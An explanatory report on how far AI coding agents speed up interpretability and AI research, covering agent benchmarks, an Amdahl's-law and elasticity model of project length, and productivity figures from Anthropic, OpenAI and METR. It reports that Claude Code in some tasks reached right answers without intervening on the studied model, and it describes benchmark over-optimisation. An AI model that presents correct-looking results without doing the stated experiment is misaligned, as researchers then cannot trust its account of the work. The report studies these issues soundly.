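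Agents whose code ran successfully more often did not always write better descriptions. Qwen's code ran more often than GPT-5.4's, but its descriptions were much worse. Gemini's code ran less often than Claude's, but its descriptions were about as good. In a sample of 17 components, human raters judged GPT-5.4's planned tests the soundest, at 1.71 out of 2 against 1.24 for Claude, though the raters agreed only moderately. Almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed, so many of its good tests produced no evidence.

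Many of the failures were ordinary bugs. The agents gave arrays the wrong shape, misused functions from TransformerLens, a common interpretability library, and miscounted positions because of a marker at the start of the text. Khan and colleagues think better helper functions could prevent many of these errors without changing how the agent reasons. But their measure counts code as failing only if it stops with an error, so code that reads the wrong position and returns a plausible number still counts as having run successfully. Even Claude's share of correct analysis code may therefore be lower than 93%.

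The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, using the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, in about 77% of cases, but intervened on the model being studied in only 15. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Grading only the task statements would not have revealed this, so in routine work a researcher can't assume an agent ran the experiment just because its answer is right.

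The benchmark's circuits are small, with two components on average. Khan and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result suggests that scores on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

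Running HyVE with the three commercial models cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit. At that price, a researcher could reasonably start from its draft explanations even if half of them need correcting, provided that checking a draft takes less time than writing one.

### Finding and explaining features

HyVE starts with a known circuit, but a researcher with a new SAE may have thousands of features and not know which to examine. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which both finds features and explains them.

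To find features for Spanish, for example, InterpAgent runs groups of prompts through the model and records how strongly each feature activates. It then uses a statistical test to check whether each feature is more active on one group than on the rest, correcting for the number of features tested. The search is deliberately permissive. For five language families it returned 8,353 candidates, and a language model that screened them for relevance kept 69. The statistical procedure is fixed in advance, so running it tests an agent's coding much less than HyVE's task does.

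To explain a feature, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate it if the proposed explanation is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It measures the activations, scores the explanation on seven metrics, and revises it. One feature's first label was about knowledge and troubleshooting in technology, but the revised label identified informal French. When different explanations do about equally well, InterpAgent reports all of them.

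Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original label for each feature with up to four revised ones. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They read this as a consistent improvement, but the comparison favours revision. With four revised labels and a random ranking, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to 80%, and GPT-4o mini is below it. The win rates therefore don't show that revision usually helps, although the French example shows that it can.

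Researchers who analysed a small model of Python code by hand had identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks. InterpAgent's search found two of them. The search looks for differences between prompt groups, so it missed a neuron that responds to both single and double quotes. It missed the other because that neuron acts at a point in the model that the search didn't measure. These misses were partly due to the setup, which a researcher who knew about these limits could have changed.

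InterpAgent then wrote explanations for 14 neurons it had found in the same model. On average, the explanations correctly predicted whether a new prompt would activate the neuron 75% of the time. Accuracy was 100% for the neuron that responds to Python's error-handling blocks and 69% for the one that responds to class definitions. Finding a neuron that responds to a category was therefore easier than describing exactly when it responds.

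Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that their method, InterpAgent, cuts the analysis from about one researcher-day to under two minutes. That would be a speedup of more than 200 times for an eight-hour day, but the human analysis explained how the neurons work together in a circuit, whereas InterpAgent looked for neurons that mark categories its users had already defined. The two minutes probably cover only the search, since explaining a single feature took about three minutes in the paper's cost test. InterpAgent does save time on the search, which is routine once somebody has chosen the categories.

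### When the goal has a score

Agents do best when a program can score every attempt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the clearest example, which comes from outside interpretability. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

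Anthropic set the goal and the scoring measure in advance. Claude had to find the method, which is slightly more than routine work, but after each attempt it could see whether the code had become faster. A researcher who wants to know what an attention head does has no such measure. Anthropic also cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much the original code could be improved, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speedup. The comparison over time is more useful. In less than a year, Claude's results went from slightly worse than what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far better.

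*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports a similar result. Working alone overnight, Claude raised an SAE's score on artificial data, where the true features are known, from 0.88 to 0.95. The score combines how many true features the SAE finds with how few false ones it reports. With occasional human advice over the next day, Claude raised it to 0.97, which the author had considered the ceiling. In the discussion below the post, however, a commenter who appears to be the author suspects that Claude had over-optimised for this one artificial dataset. Agents can do the routine work of trying hundreds of variants, but the more variants they try, the more likely it is that the best score is partly luck.

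Anthropic also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. This is good evidence that agents can get other people's research code working, though the papers were not specifically about interpretability.

The evidence on debugging large systems is thinner. In one case, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours instead of two or three days. This is a single case that the company chose to publish, but a fix for a crash is easy to confirm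 because everyone can see when the crashes stop.

### The routine tasks one by one

No study has scored agents separately on each routine task in interpretability, so the ratings below are judgements based on experiments that usually combined several tasks. The models in these experiments date from 2026 or earlier, and most have successors, so the ratings are more likely to be too low than too high.

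| Task | How well agents do it | Evidence | Where evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Well, when someone has specified the data | Goodfire's agent used a supplied genome; Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's wrote its own test prompts, less reliably for features that depend on context | Whether agents notice a badly chosen control set, like the one that misled the IOI team |
| Activation caching | Well with the best models, on small networks | Khan and colleagues: 52% to 93% of all code ran without error, including caching | A separate score for caching; how often code runs but reads the wrong layer or position |
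| Sweeps | Very well, if each run produces a trustworthy score | Gains on artificial SAE data; outside interpretability, Anthropic's 52-fold speedup | Whether the best settings still work on real models |
| Plotting | Apparently well | Finished figures from Goodfire's examples | Any success rate; how often a plot misleads |
| Debugging | Well when the fault causes a visible error, though the results vary by model | Error rates from Khan and colleagues; one large incident at Anthropic | How many silent errors agents find, and how many they add |
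| Large-scale infrastructure | Promising, but unproven for interpretability | The same Anthropic incident, from general AI engineering | Any published test on collecting and shuffling activations from a frontier model |

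## How a faster routine part changes the length of a project

However good coding agents become at routine work, they can't save more time than that work used to take. Amdahl's law expresses this limit as a formula. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which can run part of a program all at once but have to run the rest step by step. Similarly, in a research project with coding agents, routine engineering is the part that gets faster.

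Suppose a project takes T hours without AI. The routine part takes pT hours, where p is the routine share, and the remaining (1 − p)T hours go to research judgement, along with reading, meetings and writing. If agents let the researcher finish the routine part s times as fast, it takes pT/s hours, and the whole project takes (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old length by the new one gives the speedup of the whole project, S:

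S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a 400-hour project, or ten 40-hour weeks, with 240 hours of routine work, p is 0.6. We call the other 160 hours judgement. If s is 10, the routine part shrinks to 24 hours and the project takes 184 hours, which is 2.2 times as fast. Even if agents did the routine part instantly, the project would still take 160 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), or 2.5.

The overall speedup depends heavily on p. With s still at 10, a 400-hour project takes 256 hours if p is 0.4 (1.6 times as fast) and 112 hours if p is 0.8 (3.6 times as fast). Raising s from 10 to 100 in the original example only increases the speedup from 2.2 to about 2.5. Estimates of p range from roughly 30% for some small-model projects to 75% for some large-model ones, so knowing p better would improve a forecast more than knowing exactly how fast the agents are.

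*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes the same calculation for chip design. If writing candidate designs takes 20% of the time, a tool that writes them 20 times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and an instant tool would raise that to 1.25. It adds that AI could still bring large gains overall, because it may also speed up specification, debugging and verification. In the 400-hour project, handing agents another 40 hours of what had been judgement work would save 36 hours at the same tenfold speed, while making the existing routine part instant would save only 24.

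### The hours that checking adds

The formula so far assumes that agents create no new work for people. In practice, somebody has to check what they produce, for instance by reading the code or rerunning an analysis. Let c be the new review hours as a fraction of the original project. Then

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + c)

With 60 added hours of checking, c is 0.15, the project takes 244 hours, and the speedup falls from 2.2 to 1.6. Only added hours count towards c, because the original 400 hours already include the time the researcher would have spent checking their own code.

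At s = 10, an hour of the old routine work becomes 6 minutes of directing the agent. Checking adds another 15 minutes, because the project's 60 hours of checking are spread over 240 hours of routine work. The total is 21 minutes, and even an instant agent would only reduce it to 15. Halving the checking would save 30 hours in this project, compared with 12 hours from doubling the agents' speed.

If checking took 216 hours, it would cancel the whole gain. Agents save working time only if c is smaller than p(1 − 1/s), the fraction of the project they save before checking. Anthropic expects a related problem in its own work, where human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it. Chan and colleagues suggest that human work could shift towards checking that agents designed and ran experiments correctly.

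*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) further divides human effort into specifying the task, breaking it into pieces, checking the output and correcting errors. It models a task as a long series of decisions, a fixed fraction of which are novel, meaning that the agent can't guess what the person wants. In one simulation where 30% of the decisions were novel, human effort was 84% of what the task would take without AI when the agent was weaker, and 36% when it was much better. Nearly all of the improvement came from having fewer errors to correct. Specifying the novel decisions took 30% of the effort needed without AI in both cases.

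When 80% of the decisions were novel, using the weaker agent took about twice as much human effort as doing the task without AI. Liang chose all of these settings, including a rule that correcting an error takes twice as much effort as specifying a decision, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the simulation is a good reason to expect c to depend on the kind of work. An agent's first attempt at something like path patching would probably need much more correction than its tenth sweep.

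### Working hours and calendar time

The 400 hours include only time when somebody is working. Suppose the project also involves four weeks of waiting for training runs, when the researcher can do nothing useful on it. With the ten weeks of work, the project takes 14 weeks. At s = 10, with no added checking, the work shrinks to 4.6 weeks, but the runs take as long as before, so the project takes 8.6 weeks. Working hours fall by 54%, but calendar time falls by only 39%. With the 60 hours of checking, the project takes 10.1 weeks.

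A notebook study of GPT-2 small involves almost no waiting, so the two measures nearly agree. They differ more for large SAEs, and probably most for research on improving the models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, and that tests of AI agents on research tasks don't account for such delays.

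Faster engineering can make the wait for training runs longer. If agents make experiments easy to set up, a team may launch twice as many runs on the same chips. If that doubles the wait to eight weeks, the project would take 12.6 weeks, and most of the calendar time saved would be lost. The team would have more results, though, which may justify the extra time.

Calendar time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before it. If an engineer spends three weeks writing analysis tools during a four-week training run, an agent that writes the tools in a day won't shorten the project. Rearranging the steps can shorten a project without reducing the amount of work. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives the example of checking early output while the system is still generating more. If the researcher in the 8.6-week project could do two weeks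 of work during the training runs, the project would take 6.6 weeks.

The agents' running time can also be on the critical path. Because s compares human hours, an agent that needs ten minutes of instruction and then works alone for six hours has a very high s. If it runs overnight, those six hours may not delay anyone. But a researcher who needs the result to decide what to try next has to wait for it.

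Teams also spend time fitting their work together. Liang models this time as growing with team size and with how much each person's agents produce. When agents cut the human work in a large task to a tenth, the shortest possible completion time falls only from 100 units to 55, and the best team size falls from 100 people to 18. These numbers also depend on values that Liang assumed. A one-person interpretability project would avoid this delay.

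### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that a project still needs the same amount of each kind of work after one kind becomes faster. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists this fixed division of work as one of the original formula's assumptions and argues that modern computers no longer satisfy them. Researchers can also change how a project's work is divided, and faster routine work gives them several reasons to do so.

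Researchers can keep the project at its old length and do more in it. If routine work goes ten times faster (s = 10), the 240 hours once spent on it would be enough for what used to take 2,400. Liang connects this choice to Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl based on the observation that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. The IOI team, for example, could have run the checks they left out, but their paper would not have come out any earlier.

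Researchers can also take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Because no one would have spent four years on those fixes, counting that time as saved would greatly exaggerate how much sooner the company finishes its planned work.

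One person may run several projects at once, working on one while waiting on another. Two projects like the 400-hour one contain 20 weeks of work without agents and 9.2 weeks at s = 10. If the researcher can fill all the waiting in each project with work on the other, their output more than doubles. Neither project finishes sooner than it would have alone, and each may finish later if the researcher is busy with the other when a training run ends. These figures leave out the effort of switching between projects.

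Finally, experiments can replace some careful thought. Suppose that extra routine experiments, which would take 200 hours without agents, spare the researcher 40 hours of reasoning about which experiments to run. Without agents, running them would lengthen the project by 160 hours. At s = 10, they take only 20 hours, so the project shrinks from 184 hours to 164. The first sweep in the IOI project was an exchange of this kind, since patching all 144 heads was easier than arguing about which ones were likely to matter.

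Extra experiments can replace only some of the judgement in a project. However many extra sweeps the IOI team ran, they would still have had to judge whether an explanation that failed its hardest test was worth publishing. Extra experiments may also call for more judgement, because somebody has to work out what each result means.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If routine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to judgement, researchers use about σ% more routine work for each unit of judgement. When σ is 0, the proportions are fixed, just as each bicycle frame needs two wheels whatever wheels cost. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

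The standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, known as CES, is

Y = (a·R^ρ + (1 − a)·J^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, R is the amount of routine work done, J is the amount of judgement, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Because R measures work rather than hours, one human hour at s = 10 adds ten times as much to R as before. At σ = 1, ρ is 0 and the formula is undefined, but its limit is R^a·J^(1−a).

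If the researcher chooses the mix that produces the original output in the fewest hours, the speedup is

S = (1 − p + p·s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, this formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the speedup approaches s^p. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for a research budget instead of a researcher's hours. The table applies the formula to the 400-hour project at s = 10, with no added checking.

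| σ | Hours of judgement | Hours of routine work | Total hours | Speedup | Limit as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 160 | 24 | 184 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 94 | 45 | 139 | 2.9 | 6.25 |
| 1 (middle case) | 40 | 60 | 100 | 4.0 | None |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4 | 59 | 63 | 6.4 | None |

At σ = 0.5, the researcher does nearly twice as much routine work as before, which would have taken about 448 hours at the old speed, and spends 66 fewer hours on judgement. The project speeds up more than it would under Amdahl's law, but the speedup still has a limit. At σ = 1, judgement takes 40% of the hours, the same share as before the agents arrived. Judgement takes a growing share of the time as routine work gets faster only when σ is below 1.

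The last row is hard to believe for a whole interpretability project, since it leaves four hours for choosing the hypotheses, interpreting the results and writing the paper. Routine work might substitute for judgement at some points in the exploration stage, when a researcher can plot everything instead of deciding what to plot. But over a whole project σ is probably well below 1, though nobody seems to have estimated it for interpretability.

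Substitution saves less time when someone has to check the extra experiments. If every routine task that used to take an hour still needs 15 minutes of checking, the best mix at σ = 0.5 takes 228 hours, compared with 244 for a fixed mix. That saves 16 hours, down from 45 without checking. A team that leaves checking out of its plans would therefore run too many experiments.

### Economic evidence on bottlenecks

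The economic studies deal with research in general or with making AI models more capable, so their estimates apply to interpretability only by analogy. Jones cites an earlier study, with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. That study was about how the abilities of human team members combine, so it's uncertain whether agents and researchers would combine in the same way.

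Jones also notes that a computer can do the matrix calculation for a large regression in about a minute, while an economist would need a lifetime to do it by hand. Yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that a field's other tasks can still limit its progress after one task becomes enormously faster. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, which do a much wider range of tasks than a regression program.

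Jones associates Amdahl's law with a σ of 0.5, which seems to contradict the table, but the value depends on how people use the time they save. If they keep spending the same hours on every task, σ = 0.5 gives the law's formula. If they move the saved hours to the tasks that still hold them up, as a sensible researcher would, σ = 0 gives it.

In Jones's model, the range of tasks that AI can do matters far more than how well it does them. In one set of examples, machines initially account for a third of research spending and σ is 0.5. Making those machines infinitely productive would make research 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, research would be at most 4 times as fast, and if it took over 90% of them, at most 225 times. An interpretability team would therefore gain more from an agent that could reliably take on even part of the judgement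 than from one that plots faster.

Estimates of σ for AI research itself conflict. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies divided their spending between research staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and implies that the two inputs are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the companies' largest models instead of raw computing power. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs the two inputs in a fixed ratio.

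The data can't show which estimate is better, because there are only 27 yearly observations and the amount of computing used for research is a rough guess. Economists sometimes assume a value instead. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets σ between scientists and computing power to 1. For interpretability, the two estimates suggest that the answer may depend on the model under study. Experiments on GPT-2 get cheaper as chips improve, so researchers can try things instead of reasoning about them. Experiments on the newest frontier models may get more expensive every year, in which case it remains useful to think carefully about which ones to run.

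Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI that speeds up AI research could make progress accelerate without extra people or computing power. They show how such an acceleration could be only a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes, and AI improves only one of them. At first, each improvement cuts the total cost noticeably. As the improved process becomes very cheap, the other accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost, and further improvements barely reduce the total. The spurt then stalls unless AI improves the second process too.

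At the start of the 400-hour project, making routine work 1% faster shortens the project by about 0.6%. At s = 10, routine work takes only 24 of the 184 hours, so making it another 1% faster shortens the project by about 0.13%. If agents kept improving at a steady rate, but only at routine work, each improvement would shorten the project by less than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate for AI research as a whole. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point, by spreading a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points that separate two Claude models. They think the fourfold figure is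 probably too high, but also that the effect of each point has been growing. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers say that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Agents that fall short of the 15% threshold may still save a lot of time. The threshold concerns whether AI progress can keep accelerating from one generation of models to the next, and a single interpretability project could become twice as fast without bringing that any closer.

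### When projects get shorter and when only the bottleneck moves

Automating routine work reduces the working hours in a project if it saves more hours than it adds in checking. The project finishes earlier only if some of the saved time was on the critical path and new delays don't use it up. Judgement becomes the bottleneck when it takes longer than the routine work. If the mix of work stays fixed, this happens once s is greater than p/(1 − p), where s is the factor by which routine work speeds up and p is its original share of the hours.

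Automation can move the bottleneck without shortening the project. If agents made the routine part of the 400-hour project ten times as fast but their output needed 216 hours of checking, the researcher would spend 24 hours on routine work instead of 240 and still finish after 400 hours. Calendar time would also stay the same if all the routine work took place during a training run that lasted as long as before.

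With little or no checking, the project shrinks from 400 hours to 184 while judgement grows from 40% of the hours to 87%, even though the researcher spends the same time on it. At p = 0.6, judgement becomes the larger part, and so the bottleneck, once s passes 1.5. At that point agents have cut the project from 400 hours to 320, and they can still save up to 160 more. In a small-model project with a p of 0.4, judgement is the larger part from the beginning, but agents can still cut the work from 400 hours to 256.

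## How much research teams have sped up so far

Those calculations use assumed values, but several companies and outside researchers have published figures for real teams. Most cover AI research or software development in general, not interpretability. The results range from developers who took 19% longer with AI to engineers who merged eight times as much code. Much of the variation comes from what people counted. Some counted activity, such as lines of code, experiments and hours of agent time, while others counted finished work, such as software releases, papers and better models. Staff estimates of their own productivity fall between the two, because staff have to judge how much of their activity was worth doing.

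### Code counts and staff estimates at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic took both figures from its own records. It calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

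The 80% covers only code merged for production. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, which are closer to what an interpretability researcher writes in a notebook. Neither percentage measures time saved. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, while an agent adds 400 lines for dashboards nobody had planned. The agent writes 80% of the code and total output is five times as high, but the planned work moves no faster. For this reason, a post from Redwood Research guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

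In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The wording should exclude extra projects taken on only because AI made them easy, so this is a better measure than counting lines of code. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The respondents may have included interpretability researchers, but the median covers all the research teams together.

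Faster routine work alone can't easily explain a fourfold gain. If the mix of work stayed fixed, the routine share, p, would have to be at least 75%, the top of the range estimated above for large-model interpretability projects. Either the respondents had unusually routine jobs, or Claude also helped with some of the judgement, or many respondents overestimated their gains.

Anthropic's earlier staff surveys were much smaller. The one about Claude Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and Anthropic used it in a February 2026 report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. In a May 2026 review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. It also found that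 Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The March poll had a larger sample, but that doesn't correct the estimate if most people overestimate.

### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

Anthropic has since tried to measure automation without asking staff how productive they feel. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development tasks on Epoch's scale from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. It used its own models to rate the tasks.

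Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it does most of the work and a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none had reached level 5, full autonomy. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, where a person still directs Claude closely.

The 26% therefore doesn't measure how much research happens without people or how many hours Claude saves. Suppose, for illustration, that the percentages were shares of the original working hours, and that Claude cut human time by 90% on the work it leads and saved nothing on work below level 3. If it also halved the human time on level 3 tasks, the company's research would go 2.2 times as fast. If it saved a quarter of that time, the speedup would be 1.65, and if it saved none, 1.3. The result depends mostly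 on level 3, the large middle category, and the index doesn't measure how much time Claude saves there.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate the change in daily work. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into level 4.

The index covers AI research as a whole, but Anthropic's figures on computing power give some indication of how safety research compares. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and development, and about 12% of that for the part that AI drove. Safety researchers may therefore rely on agents at least as much as their colleagues do. The gap could also arise because large training runs, which have little to do with safety, take up so much of the total.

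### Faster staff and faster progress

When Anthropic published the fourfold estimate, it was unclear what had become four times as large. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which counts everything people did, however unimportant. Another, called serial labour acceleration, is the number X at which the company would be equally happy keeping AI or having its staff work without AI but X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

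Parallel labour acceleration instead measures how many times larger a staff without AI would have to be to do the same work. A given multiple represents a smaller speedup on this measure, because ten people can't finish a project ten times as fast as one.

The post's author, who does not work at Anthropic, guesses with low confidence that the serial speed-up there was about 1.55x, or about 1.75x for research engineering alone. The author also thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

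The same post estimates how faster staff would affect AI progress. It models research progress as the speed of labour, raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the computing power for experiments, raised to the power 0.45. This is the middle case from the previous section, where σ equals 1. If staff worked four times as fast with unchanged computing power, research progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. The author attributes two-thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. To double the speed of overall progress, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast. If they worked 1.55 times as fast, which is the author's guess, overall progress would be about 18% faster.

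These results depend heavily on the exponent. The author considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold labour speedup makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), which describes its tests of the model, reports no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Anthropic had used a doubling of progress as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it assessed Mythos Preview. The finding is compatible with the staff poll, because even a true fourfold gain in labour would not double progress on the Redwood post's central values. It is also little evidence about interpretability on small models, which depends much less on computing power.

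### How often OpenAI's agents need help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looks at individual tasks. An AI classifier read researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The classifier did not measure how long the interventions took. An agent that needs a five-minute correction on a six-hour task still saves most of a day, but only if somebody notices that it has gone wrong.

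In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report in the series, gave success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes.

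Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The comparisons with interpretability are approximate and don't come from OpenAI.

| Type of task | Success without help | Nearest equivalent in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Watching an SAE train |
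| Answering technical questions | 72% | Working out how a library or a cluster behaves |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Starting a sweep of SAE settings |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | Building a test set with known answers |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% | Collecting activations from a model spread over many chips |

If these comparisons hold, agents working alone are weakest at the infrastructure work that makes large-model interpretability require so much engineering. The projects with the largest engineering share (p) would then get the smallest speedup on that share (s), at least for now.

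The overall success rate also suggests that routine work isn't yet ten times as fast. Suppose agents finish 46% of the routine hours in a project without using any human time, and people do the rest at the old speed. Routine work then takes 54% as long, so s is about 1.9. A 400-hour project with a p of 0.6 would take about 290 hours, a 1.4-fold speedup, compared with 184 hours at s = 10. This estimate leaves out both the time agents often save on tasks they can't finish alone and the time people spend writing instructions and checking results.

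Agent activity has grown much faster than the success rate. Infobae reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's September report says that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but it adds that the company had far more computing power by then. The increase in experiments therefore can't be attributed to agents alone.

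According to that report, attendance fell at the office hours teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel also fell. Counting code would not capture this change. A researcher who would once have waited until the afternoon for a colleague's answer may now get one in minutes, which shortens the project even if it saves few working hours.

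OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's contribution by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This is a parallel measure, so the serial figure would be lower and close to the Redwood post's guess about Anthropic. Infobae reported another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. That suggests a larger gain, unless an engineer who needs briefing adds much less than a full colleague. Both polls asked hypothetical questions.

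OpenAI's research ultimately produces better models, and on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. Even if the two figures were fully comparable, progress would be only about 17% faster, and more computing power could explain some or all of the difference.

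Forecasters often extrapolate from METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a person would need. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that agents manage much shorter tasks on real work inside the companies than these forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can score, which excludes much of the messy work in real research. Naam is probably right about today's gap, but its growth is harder to interpret, because researchers may hand over more awkward tasks as agents improve.

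The success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report are not comparable, because Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how many hours they would take a person. A fully specified task may take far longer than an open-ended one. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction.

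### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure speedup without relying on self-reports. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers still believed that AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. The tools in that trial are now far out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still the best reason to doubt self-reports like Anthropic's.

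METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it, and the 47 new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

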